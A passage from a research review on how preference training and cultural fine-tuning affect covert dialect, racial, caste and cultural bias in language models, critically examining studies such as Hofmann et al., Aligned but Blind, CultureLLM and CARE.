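where a_i is the prompt with the i-th tweet in AAE and s_i is the same prompt with its translation. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A positive average means that the model links the trait to AAE, a negative one that it links the trait to the standard dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects. That is closer to real use, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, but a difference in the scores may then come from the topic.

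The traits came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. Raters later scored each adjective from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly to African American English were less favourable than the ones participants had chosen for African Americans in any of the studies, including the one from 1933. But when the prompt named Black people outright, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable.

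Dialect also affected the models' decisions. The researchers asked for a verdict on an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the defendant's only statement. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect. In a murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for the standard dialect. Real cases include other evidence, which might outweigh the dialect. The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random noise. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could explain the results.

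To see the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it. In the table, "strength" is how much more strongly the model links the group to the 1933 stereotypes than to other traits.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
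| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Only the changes in the rows where the prompt names race are statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface but leaves it in place underneath. They also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger implicit prejudice, but the rise from 0.15 to 0.19 is not statistically significant. With nine prompts per model, the comparison could also have missed a modest improvement. GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in more than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback.

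### Training one model and testing it before and after

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did their own preference training, using LoRA on the base version of Llama 3 8B. They tried DPO, ORPO and RLOO with Anthropic's public comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Like DPO, ORPO trains directly on the pairs of answers, but it needs no reference model because it works with the odds of each answer. RLOO uses a reward model and, like GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt, then reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the others.

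The table gives average association scores for unfavourable, neutral and favourable traits. A positive score means the traits are associated with AAE in the implicit test, or with Black people in the explicit test, where the prompts name a racial group. The last row shows Meta's own chat version, which had far more post-training.

| Model | Implicit: unfavourable | Implicit: neutral | Implicit: favourable | Explicit: unfavourable | Explicit: neutral | Explicit: favourable |
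| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 base | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.34 | −0.23 |
| after DPO | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.35 | −0.80 | −0.59 |
| after ORPO | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.37 | −0.11 | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| after RLOO | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.36 | −0.34 |

The base model links both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to AAE, and neutral ones to neither dialect. All three methods left that pattern in place. Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes as marginal, but the link between AAE and unfavourable traits grew more than marginally. Its score rose from 0.35 to between 0.43 and 0.61. An unfavourable trait was about 1.4 times as probable after AAE as after the standard dialect in the base model, and between 1.5 and 1.8 times as probable after training.

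Llama 3 Instruct looks better, with a score of 0.15, but its scores for favourable and neutral traits also fell, perhaps only because adjectives of any kind became less likely after AAE. The gap between unfavourable and favourable traits is a fairer measure of prejudice, and it grew from 0.12 in the base model to 0.18 in the Instruct version. After DPO it was 0.31. By this measure, none of the post-trained versions improved on the base model.

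The explicit scores changed more, but the change is hard to call an improvement. After DPO, the model linked both unfavourable and favourable traits more strongly to white people. These scores are also noisy, because the prompts drew on only eight words for racial groups.

Barnhart and colleagues also trained for three passes instead of one, tried two other preference datasets, and repeated DPO on Mistral 7B. Mistral started with a different pattern of associations, and DPO changed that pattern even less. Almost all the models associated AAE with less prestigious jobs when the tweets were unrelated.

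Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO made the associations harder to shift. When DPO followed SFT on 100,000 examples, the average trait score moved by 0.05 on paired tweets, compared with 0.18 without SFT. When the prompts named race, it moved by −0.03 instead of −0.37. Liu and colleagues likewise found that balanced preference data barely shifts a political leaning once SFT has established it. However, the run with SFT also used larger batches and a different optimiser, which may explain part of the difference.

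To test whether the models had simply seen too little AAE, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 of Anthropic's comparisons into the dialect and trained a model on only the translations. Traits in general shifted towards AAE, by 0.16 on paired tweets and 0.26 on unrelated ones, but the overall pattern persisted, as one would expect from the data. Translation changed the dialect of both answers in a pair but not the difference between them, so no pair taught the model to judge the same message alike in either dialect.

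These null results are weaker evidence if the training itself didn't work. Barnhart and colleagues scored the models' answers with two reward models. DPO on Llama 3 improved both scores, but ORPO and RLOO each lowered one, and DPO on Mistral lowered both. Therefore, only the Llama 3 runs with DPO are good evidence of how successful preference training affects implicit bias.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tracked both kinds of bias while training the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with DPO, again on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They tested the models every 100 steps. In the implicit test, the model chose two names from a mixed list to complete a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad". In the explicit test, the sentence already named the groups, and the model rated its agreement. As training went on, agreement with stereotyped sentences fell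 to almost nothing, while the implicit score stayed roughly level. The tests covered stereotypes about gender, race, age and disability, but not cultures.

The two scores have different neutral points, so a low explicit score and a higher implicit one don't by themselves show a hidden bias. A model that never agrees with a stereotype scores 0 on the explicit test. On the implicit test, a model that picks one name from each group and places them at random scores 0.5, and one that never produces the stereotyped pairing scores 0. Zhao and colleagues also tested six large chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' implicit scores were between 0.27 and 0.46 for race, which is no evidence of a stereotype, and between 0.73 and 1.00 for gender and occupation, which is strong evidence of one. The flat implicit score during DPO is more informative, because it compares each model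 with itself.

Preference training and model size both widen the gap between explicit and implicit bias. Zhao and colleagues found that as Llama base models get larger, explicit bias falls and implicit bias rises. At 405 billion weights, the explicit bias score was 0.03 and the implicit bias score was about 0.72. Hofmann and colleagues found the same pattern in the older models they tested.

### Why a safeguard may fail to trigger

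These results don't explain how a model can reject a stereotype in response to one prompt and reproduce it in response to the next. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation inside Llama 3. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. Implicit prompts asked the model to put "black" or "white" beside words such as "wallet" and "revolver", while explicit prompts asked how strongly it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet.

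| Llama 3 70B | Base | Instruct | Unbiased result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit prompts, stereotyped answers | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts, stereotyped answers | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training thus made the implicit result much worse, whereas the earlier studies had mostly found little change. The Instruct model's result depended on how the prompt referred to race. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", stereotyped answers fell to 38.5%, which is a slight lean against the stereotype. When the prompt said that the two words were colours, 93.6% of answers were stereotyped, almost the same as with no explanation. Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model treated the words as colours even without the explanation.

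A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about the token so far. Sun and colleagues examined these activations in the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 with a technique called activation patching:

1. They ran an implicit prompt and saved the activation of "black" or "white" at a given layer.
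2. They ran a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and replaced the activation of the masked word with the saved one.
3. They measured how much the swap raised the probability of "color" and of "race", and averaged over layers. The first increase minus the second is the race-blind score.

The Instruct model scored 0.188 on ambiguous prompts, almost the same as when the prompt stated that the words were colours (0.189) and far from its score with names (−0.345). The base model scored −0.022, so it kept both meanings about equally available. The researchers infer that the safeguards a model acquires in post-training depend on its representing race. If the context leaves the meaning open and the early layers represent the words as colours, no safeguard is triggered, and the association between black and bad that the model learned in pretraining passes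 unchecked into the answer.

If that is right, strengthening the model's internal representation of race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this by saving activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the Instruct model while it processed implicit prompts. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. For weapons they fell from 90% to 57.5%, and for guilt from 100% to 82.5%. The insertion worked best in early layers, such as layers 5 to 14, and had little or no effect after layer 18.

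They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples in which a sentence used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the reply treated them as races. Training only the first 20 layers reduced stereotyped answers from 97.3% to about 42%, slightly below the unbiased 50%. Training only the later layers reduced them to 58.7%. Early-layer training also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%. After training on the later layers or on all of them, the model failed to choose an answer in about 17% of cases on a question-answering test, sometimes even when the text made the answer clear. The rate was 3.7% after early-layer training and 0.7% before any fine-tuning.

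The experiments show that how a model reads an ambiguous word affects its answer, but the evidence about safeguards is weaker. Although post-training had suppressed explicit bias in the 70B model, the 8B Instruct model, which Sun and colleagues patched and retrained, still gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts. Its safeguards evidently weren't working well even when the subject was obvious. No one observed a safeguard switching on, and the 431 retraining examples may instead have taught the model to bring up racial fairness whenever the two words appear.

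If the model is processing "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" need not express anything about people. Sun and colleagues still count the pairing as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it makes the jump from 64.1% to 91.4% a poor guide to how the model would treat an actual Black applicant. The result with names suggests that the model might treat that person rather differently.

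### Refusals and the format of the task

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, an April 2026 audit of seven newer models, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the split between explicit and implicit bias extends to other groups. They sent the models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and country. The researchers all work at Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps. They argue that models counter stereotypes in tasks that look like tests of bias but reproduce them in other tasks. In their opening example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin (a member of a priestly caste) or a Chamar (a member of a caste long treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee. It then fills the blank in "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred" with "Brahmin".

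Their tables don't support the general claim. The scores below are the share of answers that were stereotyped, excluding refusals. The two explicit tasks are decisions and plausibility judgements.

| Model | Decision between two people | More plausible sentence | Sentence completion | Fill in the blank | Choice of continuation | Assigning roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
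| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grok-4.1 (no reasoning) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Grok-4.1 (reasoning) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Of the tasks in the set, decisions test bias most openly, and 98% of the answers to them were stereotyped, compared with 81.5% of sentence completions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.85 on explicit tasks and 0.47 on implicit ones, the reverse of the pattern Kumar and colleagues claim, though they present the model as its clearest example. Four of the seven models scored higher on the explicit tasks. Scores also varied greatly between tasks of the same kind. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always chose the stereotyped word to fill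 a blank but rarely chose the stereotyped continuation of a story.

The audit better supports a narrower claim, that models suppress stereotypes by refusing to answer. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts and 1.6% of the sentence completions. It gave the stereotyped answer to every decision prompt it did answer. The models also refused more often when the wording was hostile. In the fill-in task, they refused 8.7% of prompts that asked them to match a caste to a negative description and 1.0% of those with a positive description. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Choosing "Brahmin" for "pure" implies the same caste ranking as choosing "Chamar" for "polluted", but without the insult.

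The fill-in prompt asks for the "most contextually logical" choice, and the role task asks the model to go by "common societal perceptions". Someone who knows the caste system and rejects it might give the stereotyped answer to either, so the scores near 0.99 for blanks may measure knowledge of stereotypes more than endorsement. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral on every task, but random choice among the three continuations would give 0.33. For most models, the decision scores cover only a minority of the prompts. GPT-OSS-120B's 1.00 comes from 136 scored answers to a set of 2,478 prompts. Because it answers so rarely, that score greatly overstates the harm the model does. The audit didn't include the models' base versions, so it can't show what preference training changed.

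The format of the task also affects dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as politeness and intelligence. All three models rated the AAE versions less favourably when they rated one tweet at a time, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. The differences grew when the models rated both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is also asking it to compare them, so tests on single texts may understate the bias.

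Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating each tweet's dialect made DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini more biased in side-by-side comparisons. They take this to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found models far more favourable when race was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named Black people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and avoided naming a group. The safeguards may cover named groups but not named dialects.

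They then used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the same scores it had given the standard version. Unlike the comparisons used in ordinary preference training, these examples train the model to ignore dialect. On single tweets, this reduced the bias for half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, which the training examples did not include, it reduced the bias for four traits and increased it for eight.

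Developers publish little that would show whether preference training has removed implicit bias from current models or only hidden it. They report their own tests in the system cards that accompany new models. One card from Anthropic has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), whose questions mostly name the groups concerned. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 across its standard safety tests, which include bias. A model can do well on BBQ by handling named groups well and still have the implicit bias that Hofmann and colleagues found.

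### From race in the United States to culture

Most of this evidence concerns Black and white Americans. The part that applies most to other groups is the explanation that preference training lacks the relevant examples. A comparison that teaches a model to reject an open insult doesn't teach it to ignore an indirect cue such as dialect, dress or prayer habits. In ImplicitBBQ, Vedula and colleagues found the same gap between named groups and indirect cues for religion, region and caste. Dialect bias also exists outside English. According to Kondapally and colleagues, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more negative associations with some German dialects than with standard German.

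It is less clear that bias against other groups is hidden in the same way, because training hides a bias only if it teaches the model to suppress it when someone asks openly. Developers have worked hard on that for race in the United States, but the safeguards for other groups look weaker. In the fill-in task of the 2026 audit, models refused 13.6% of negative prompts about race but only 1.7% of those about accents. In ImplicitBBQ, Llama-3.1-8B stayed biased about caste even when a scene named it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers neglect kinds of bias that have few benchmarks. In their audit, caste scored higher than race, at 0.73 against 0.61, but the confidence intervals overlap, and bias about countries, which has one benchmark, scored no higher than bias about gender, which has eight.

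The mechanism in *Aligned but Blind* is even harder to extend. It depends on "black" and "white" each meaning either a colour or a race, and "Brahmin" and "Nigerian" have no such double meaning. Indirect cues are ambiguous in a different way. A person who prays five times a day is very probably Muslim, but the text doesn't say so. A model might fail to represent the religion early enough to trigger a safeguard, or it might represent the religion but have no safeguard for such cases. Nobody has run the patching experiment on these cues.

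Preference training can also strengthen cultural defaults, such as suggesting a tiered white cake for every wedding, by amplifying whatever most raters prefer. Such a default is visible in the model's answers, but it insults nobody, so it would not trigger a safeguard, and a test built on stereotyped traits would not detect it.

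## Fine-tuning on survey answers and cultural texts

General post-training data contains little about what people in Jordan or South Korea believe or do, so some researchers write training examples that cover it. Most follow much the same recipe:

1. They choose a culture and decide who belongs to it, usually the people of a country or the speakers of a language.
2. They collect material, such as answers to the World Values Survey (WVS), descriptions of customs, or questions and answers by local people.
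3. They turn the material into prompts with target answers.
4. They fine-tune a model on these pairs, changing all its weights or, more often, using LoRA. Some train a model for each culture, others a single model that takes the culture's name from the prompt.
5. They test the model on material left out of the training, such as new questions, new countries or another kind of task.

Some of these tests measure values, some measure knowledge, and some measure stereotypes. A model can learn how important Jordanians say religion is without learning what they serve at a wedding or losing a stereotype about them.

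### From survey answers to a training pair

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) is an early and popular version of this method. It starts from 50 questions in the World Values Survey (WVS). One asks people how far they agree that "one of my main goals in life has been to make my parents ...". *CultureLLM* turns this into a prompt that asks for a number from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). For Arabic culture, the target answer is the average from Jordan and Iraq. Every other culture gets the same prompt, with its own average as the target.

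Fifty examples are too few, so GPT-4 rewrote each question in several ways, and software then replaced some words with synonyms. A filter discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much. This produced about 500 extra examples, each with the original question's answer, so they varied the wording without adding new opinions. The filter made some mistakes, such as accepting a version about the goal "to bring vanity to my parents".

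Reducing a population's survey responses to a single answer discards most of the data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results for a question about how interested people in Andorra are in politics.

| Answer | Share of Andorrans |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Very interested | 15.2% |
| 2. Somewhat interested | 29.0% |
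| 3. Not very interested | 28.3% |
| 4. Not at all interested | 27.5% |

A model trained to give the most common answer learns to say "somewhat interested", which 29% of Andorrans chose. If it is trained on the average, 2.68, the nearest answer is "not very interested". On a scale from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance from the Andorrans' answers is 0.33 for a model that always gives the most common answer and 0.06 for one that picks among the four answers at random. The error from giving a single answer is smaller on questions where most people agree.

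Exact-match tests reward giving a country's most common answer to each question. On Ziaei's questions, always doing this would have been right 63.2% of the time, while the most accurate model fine-tuned on WVS answers was right 57.9% of the time.

### Training on the whole spread of answers

Cao and colleagues kept all the percentages. They took the probability that the model gives to each option and trained it to minimise

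$$\sum_{i} P_{\text{human}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

where P(i) is the share of people, or the model's probability, for option i. The sum is zero only when the two match on every option. If the target is a single answer, P_human is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, and the sum keeps falling until the model gives that answer every time.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on answers from 46 countries to 150 World Values Survey questions, then tested them on other countries and questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human answers fell from 0.136 to 0.067.

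Most of that improvement seems to have little to do with culture. On a second measure, where 1 means identical distributions, the same model's score rose from 0.613 to 0.823. When the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786. More than four-fifths of the gain remained, so the model had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. It also scored lower on new questions (about 0.78) than on new countries (about 0.89).

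Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on the distribution of answers to 3,362 questions from opinion surveys. This reduced the gap between the models' predictions and human answers by up to 46%. Better predictions of survey answers do not show that a chatbot would give more suitable advice, and Cao and colleagues say their trained models are fit only for predicting survey answers.

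### What CultureLLM improved

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for nine cultures, which they defined by language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Each model cost about six dollars to train. The training data was about values, but in nearly all of the 59 main test sets, the model had to decide whether a text was offensive, hateful, biased, spam or something similar. The researchers assumed that people's attitudes guide their behaviour, so a model with local values should judge offence as local people do.

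On average, the single-culture models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1%, and one model trained for all nine cultures beat it by just over 4%. There was no clear gain for Korean. But in a separate test with 65 open-ended questions, where Gemini Pro compared the answers, the Korean model had the largest lead over GPT-3.5 of the nine single-culture models, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

The gains are hard to attribute to cultural values. About a third of the 50 questions concern conditions rather than values, such as how often robberies happen in the neighbourhood or whether officials count votes fairly. Li and colleagues also observed that GPT-3.5 often avoided a clear verdict, while the fine-tuned models usually gave one. A model that learns to give clear verdicts will score better on a classification test even if it has learned nothing about the culture.

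In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation when they repeated the training method on newer models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They again tested whether models could recognise offensive texts, this time in ten cultures, and scored the models from 0 to 100. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2, but the Instruct version fell from 30.0 to 28.0. Both gave fewer unusable answers after training. The Instruct version's share of unusable answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, so it had become better at following instructions but not at recognising offensive texts.

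If the models had learned about particular cultures, the one trained on Korean answers should have been the best at judging Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each model's score on its own culture by the best score any of the ten models achieved on that culture. An average ratio of 1 would mean that every model matched the best score on its own culture. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.76, which is good evidence that it did not learn ten different cultures. Qwen2.5's average of 0.92 is only weak evidence that it did, because ten identical models would also score 1.

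The researchers then added examples from NormAd, a collection of short scenarios about what is acceptable behaviour in different countries. Llama's ratio rose to 0.89 and its offence score rose by 11 points, but the scores of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 changed by less than one point. The researchers suggest that survey answers alone lack the context a model needs to apply a value to a situation, and that people do not always act on the attitudes they report. Survey answers also go out of date, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) acknowledges that even the latest WVS data may no longer be current.

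### Whether language or content matters more

Training data from another country usually differs from American data in both language and content, so an improvement could come from either. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) separated the two in a test of values, using one set of everyday moral judgements from Japan and another from the United States, Canada and Britain. In the Japanese set, for example, annotators labelled "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong, while GPT-3.5 answered that it contained no moral error.

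Jinnai machine-translated each set into the other language, which gave four training sets. He then trained three Japanese models on each set with DPO and LoRA. The table shows how often the models agreed with Japanese judgements outside the training data.

| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of these sets | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese judgements, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
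| Japanese judgements, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Western judgements, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western judgements, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

Training on Japanese judgements in English worked better than training on Western judgements in Japanese for all three models, although for Swallow the difference was less than one percentage point. Content therefore mattered more than language, but language also had an effect, since Japanese judgements worked best in Japanese. The comparison somewhat favours the Japanese set, because the test questions came from the same collection and the models may have learned its style as well as its morality. Training on one culture's judgements could also reduce accuracy on another's. After training on the Japanese set in Japanese, CALM2's accuracy on Western judgements fell from 75.4% to 46.6%.

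A model can still learn a good deal of Japanese morality from mostly Western data. In a second experiment, Jinnai translated English chatbot prompts into Japanese and had a reward model rank CALM2's answers to them. Only about 0.4% of the messages in that reward model's training data were Japanese. DPO on these rankings raised CALM2's accuracy on Japanese judgements from 55.6% to 72.1%, presumably because much of everyday morality is shared. Accuracy on Western judgements fell to 61.2%, although Jinnai writes in the paper's conclusion that both improved. Jinnai suspects that the training made the model less fluent in English.

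Li and colleagues also found that language was the less important factor. GPT-3.5 did better when they trained it on their survey examples in English than when they used translations into the local language, probably because its English was stronger.

Content seems to matter much less when the training text contains no explicit judgements. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, on passages from the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia. Each source had the same passages in Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian, and the model's task was to fill in missing stretches of text. The researchers then tested its values in 13 languages with 237 statements adapted from the WVS. For example, the model had to complete "It is ___ to do interesting work" with "important" or "unimportant".

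Fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran changed 9% to 43% of a model's answers. The direction of the change depended much more on the language of the test than on the language of the training text. After training on the Quran, the correlation between the model's German answers and those of Germans rose by 0.18, while the correlation between its Vietnamese answers and those of people in Vietnam fell by 0.15. Training on the Bible had similar effects. In most languages, the model's answers still matched people's answers poorly.

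Many of these changes may have been mostly noise. Most of the analysis used a version of mT5 with only 0.3 billion weights, which probably had weak preferences to begin with. In a side experiment with English news, Reuters articles, which the researchers classed as neutral, tended to change more answers than articles from the New Yorker or Fox News. When training in two languages changed the same answer, the sentences that most influenced the change were rarely translations of each other. The researchers therefore suspect that the text's meaning was not the main cause. This is compatible with Jinnai's results, because Jinnai's examples state judgements of the same kind that the model must give in the test, while a model trained on Bible verses has to infer any values from the text.

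### Training on customs and everyday knowledge

More recent projects depend less on survey answers. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) generates its training data from social norms and keeps the WVS for testing, with 44 questions about values for each culture. In *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues collected 3,490 questions, mainly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. A few ask for opinions, but most test knowledge of such things as food, manners, proverbs and facts that local people take for granted. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained smaller models with DPO, using the highest-rated answer to each question as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one.

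The effect varied widely between models. On questions about China, with GPT-4o as judge, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10 and Gemma 2 9B's from 6.5 to 6.9, while Mistral 7B's stayed at about 3.6. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps only a model that already has some knowledge of the culture. Llama doesn't fit that conclusion well, since it started almost as low as Mistral and gained the most. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same questions did worse than DPO. It lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on China from 7.3 to 5.4, while DPO raised it to 7.6.

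The Japanese results are better evidence that knowledge has to come before preference training. Further pretraining on Japanese text, with some instruction tuning, raised Llama 3.1 8B from 2.6 to 5.7 on questions about Japan. Preference training on CARE then added 0.3, which took it past the ordinary 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. In a separate experiment, Llama did better on Chinese and Arab questions when half of its training pairs were about other cultures than when it trained only on local questions.

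Collecting ratings from native speakers is expensive, so Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, had models write the examples for 15 cultures. The model plays 21 people, including ordinary residents and experts on the culture, and scores possible answers on how representative and distinctive they are. An answer is representative if reading it makes these simulated people more confident that it comes from the target culture. It is distinctive if it differs from the model's answers for other cultures. The model keeps the best answers, rewrites the questions to bring out the contrast between cultures, and repeats the process.

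This method could favour clichés, because the answer that makes a culture easiest to recognise is not always the one most of its people would give. But native annotators rated the examples as more accurate and more central to their culture than those in other datasets. Yao and colleagues then trained the same models on several datasets. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over cultures. The first column shows scores for knowledge, the second shows scores for the cultural fit of open-ended answers, and the last two columns cover values and opinions.

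| Method | Hard knowledge questions | Open-ended answers (1 to 5) | Global opinion survey | WVS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 38.9% | 2.10 | 53.3% | 59.7% |
| Role-play prompt, no training | 36.7% | 3.36 | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| CultureLLM data | 34.8% | 3.12 | 57.1% | 65.5% |
| Existing hand-made datasets | 40.1% | 3.35 | 57.4% | 64.7% |
| CAReDiO data | 40.2% | 3.87 | 56.2% | 65.3% |

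Training on CultureLLM's survey data improved the match with the WVS by 5.8 points but lowered the knowledge score by 4.1. The improvement should be read with caution because CultureLLM's examples also come from the WVS. Prompting the original model to play a person from the relevant country produced almost as close a match. Training on CAReDiO's data improved all four scores, and its clearest advantage over the prompt was in open-ended answers.

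That advantage almost disappears in stronger models. Gemma 3 27B's open-ended answers scored 4.63 after training on CAReDiO's data and 4.57 with the role-play prompt alone. GPT-5, which the researchers could not fine-tune, had the highest average across all the tests with only the prompt. In Guo and colleagues' study, the original Qwen2.5 7B also scored higher on Chinese culture with a role-play prompt (7.9) than the DPO-trained version did without one (7.6).

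A prompt can also contain survey data. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, gave models a question about values together with a country's majority answers to five similarly worded questions. Without these examples, Llama 3 8B did not consistently give the majority American answer to 117 of 237 questions. Adding them improved its answers to 73% of those 117. This method takes far less compute than fine-tuning, but it has the same fault as training on majority answers, because the examples contain only those answers.

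### Stereotypes in two low-resource languages

Binegde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured models' own stereotypes, which none of the tests above do. *Mitigating Cultural Bias for Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Large Language Models* covers Afaan Oromo and Amharic, two Ethiopian languages with little text online. The researchers translated StereoSet, an English collection of stereotypes, into both languages, and native speakers checked the translations.

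They combined three remedies. Data filtering removes biased text before training. Counterfactual augmentation balances the training data by adding altered copies of sentences, for example with one group's name replaced by another's. Self-debiasing works as the model writes, usually by lowering the probability of words the model would favour if prompted for biased text. Together, the three reduced measured bias by 7 to 12% in every model tested.

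Most of the measured bias therefore remained. Self-debiasing does not change the model's weights, so the reduction can't be credited to training alone. American crowdworkers wrote StereoSet, so a translation of it can show whether a model repeats American stereotypes in Amharic, but it is likely to miss stereotypes that Ethiopians hold about one another.

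## How fine-tuning moves bias between groups and narrows the range of answers

Most of the studies above measure how fine-tuning affects the culture it targets. Two studies from September 2026 also measured its effect on other groups. In one, a correction for a few American groups made a model worse for Chinese groups. In the other, fine-tuned models gave much the same answers regardless of the persona's country.

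### Correcting the five worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They put their question about the importance of God to 63 personas (23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American). Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the latest wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) doesn't cover. In the real populations, answers on the scale from 1 to 10 average 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. In China 52% of people answer 1, and 39% of Americans answer 10.

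The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and people's answers before any fine-tuning.

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bielik-11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country, and Qwen did worst on China. The baseline results for Gemma are inconsistent. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. If the human average is 2.8, a model that always answers 7 must have a distance of at least 4.2/9, or 0.47, but the table gives Gemma 0.199 for China.

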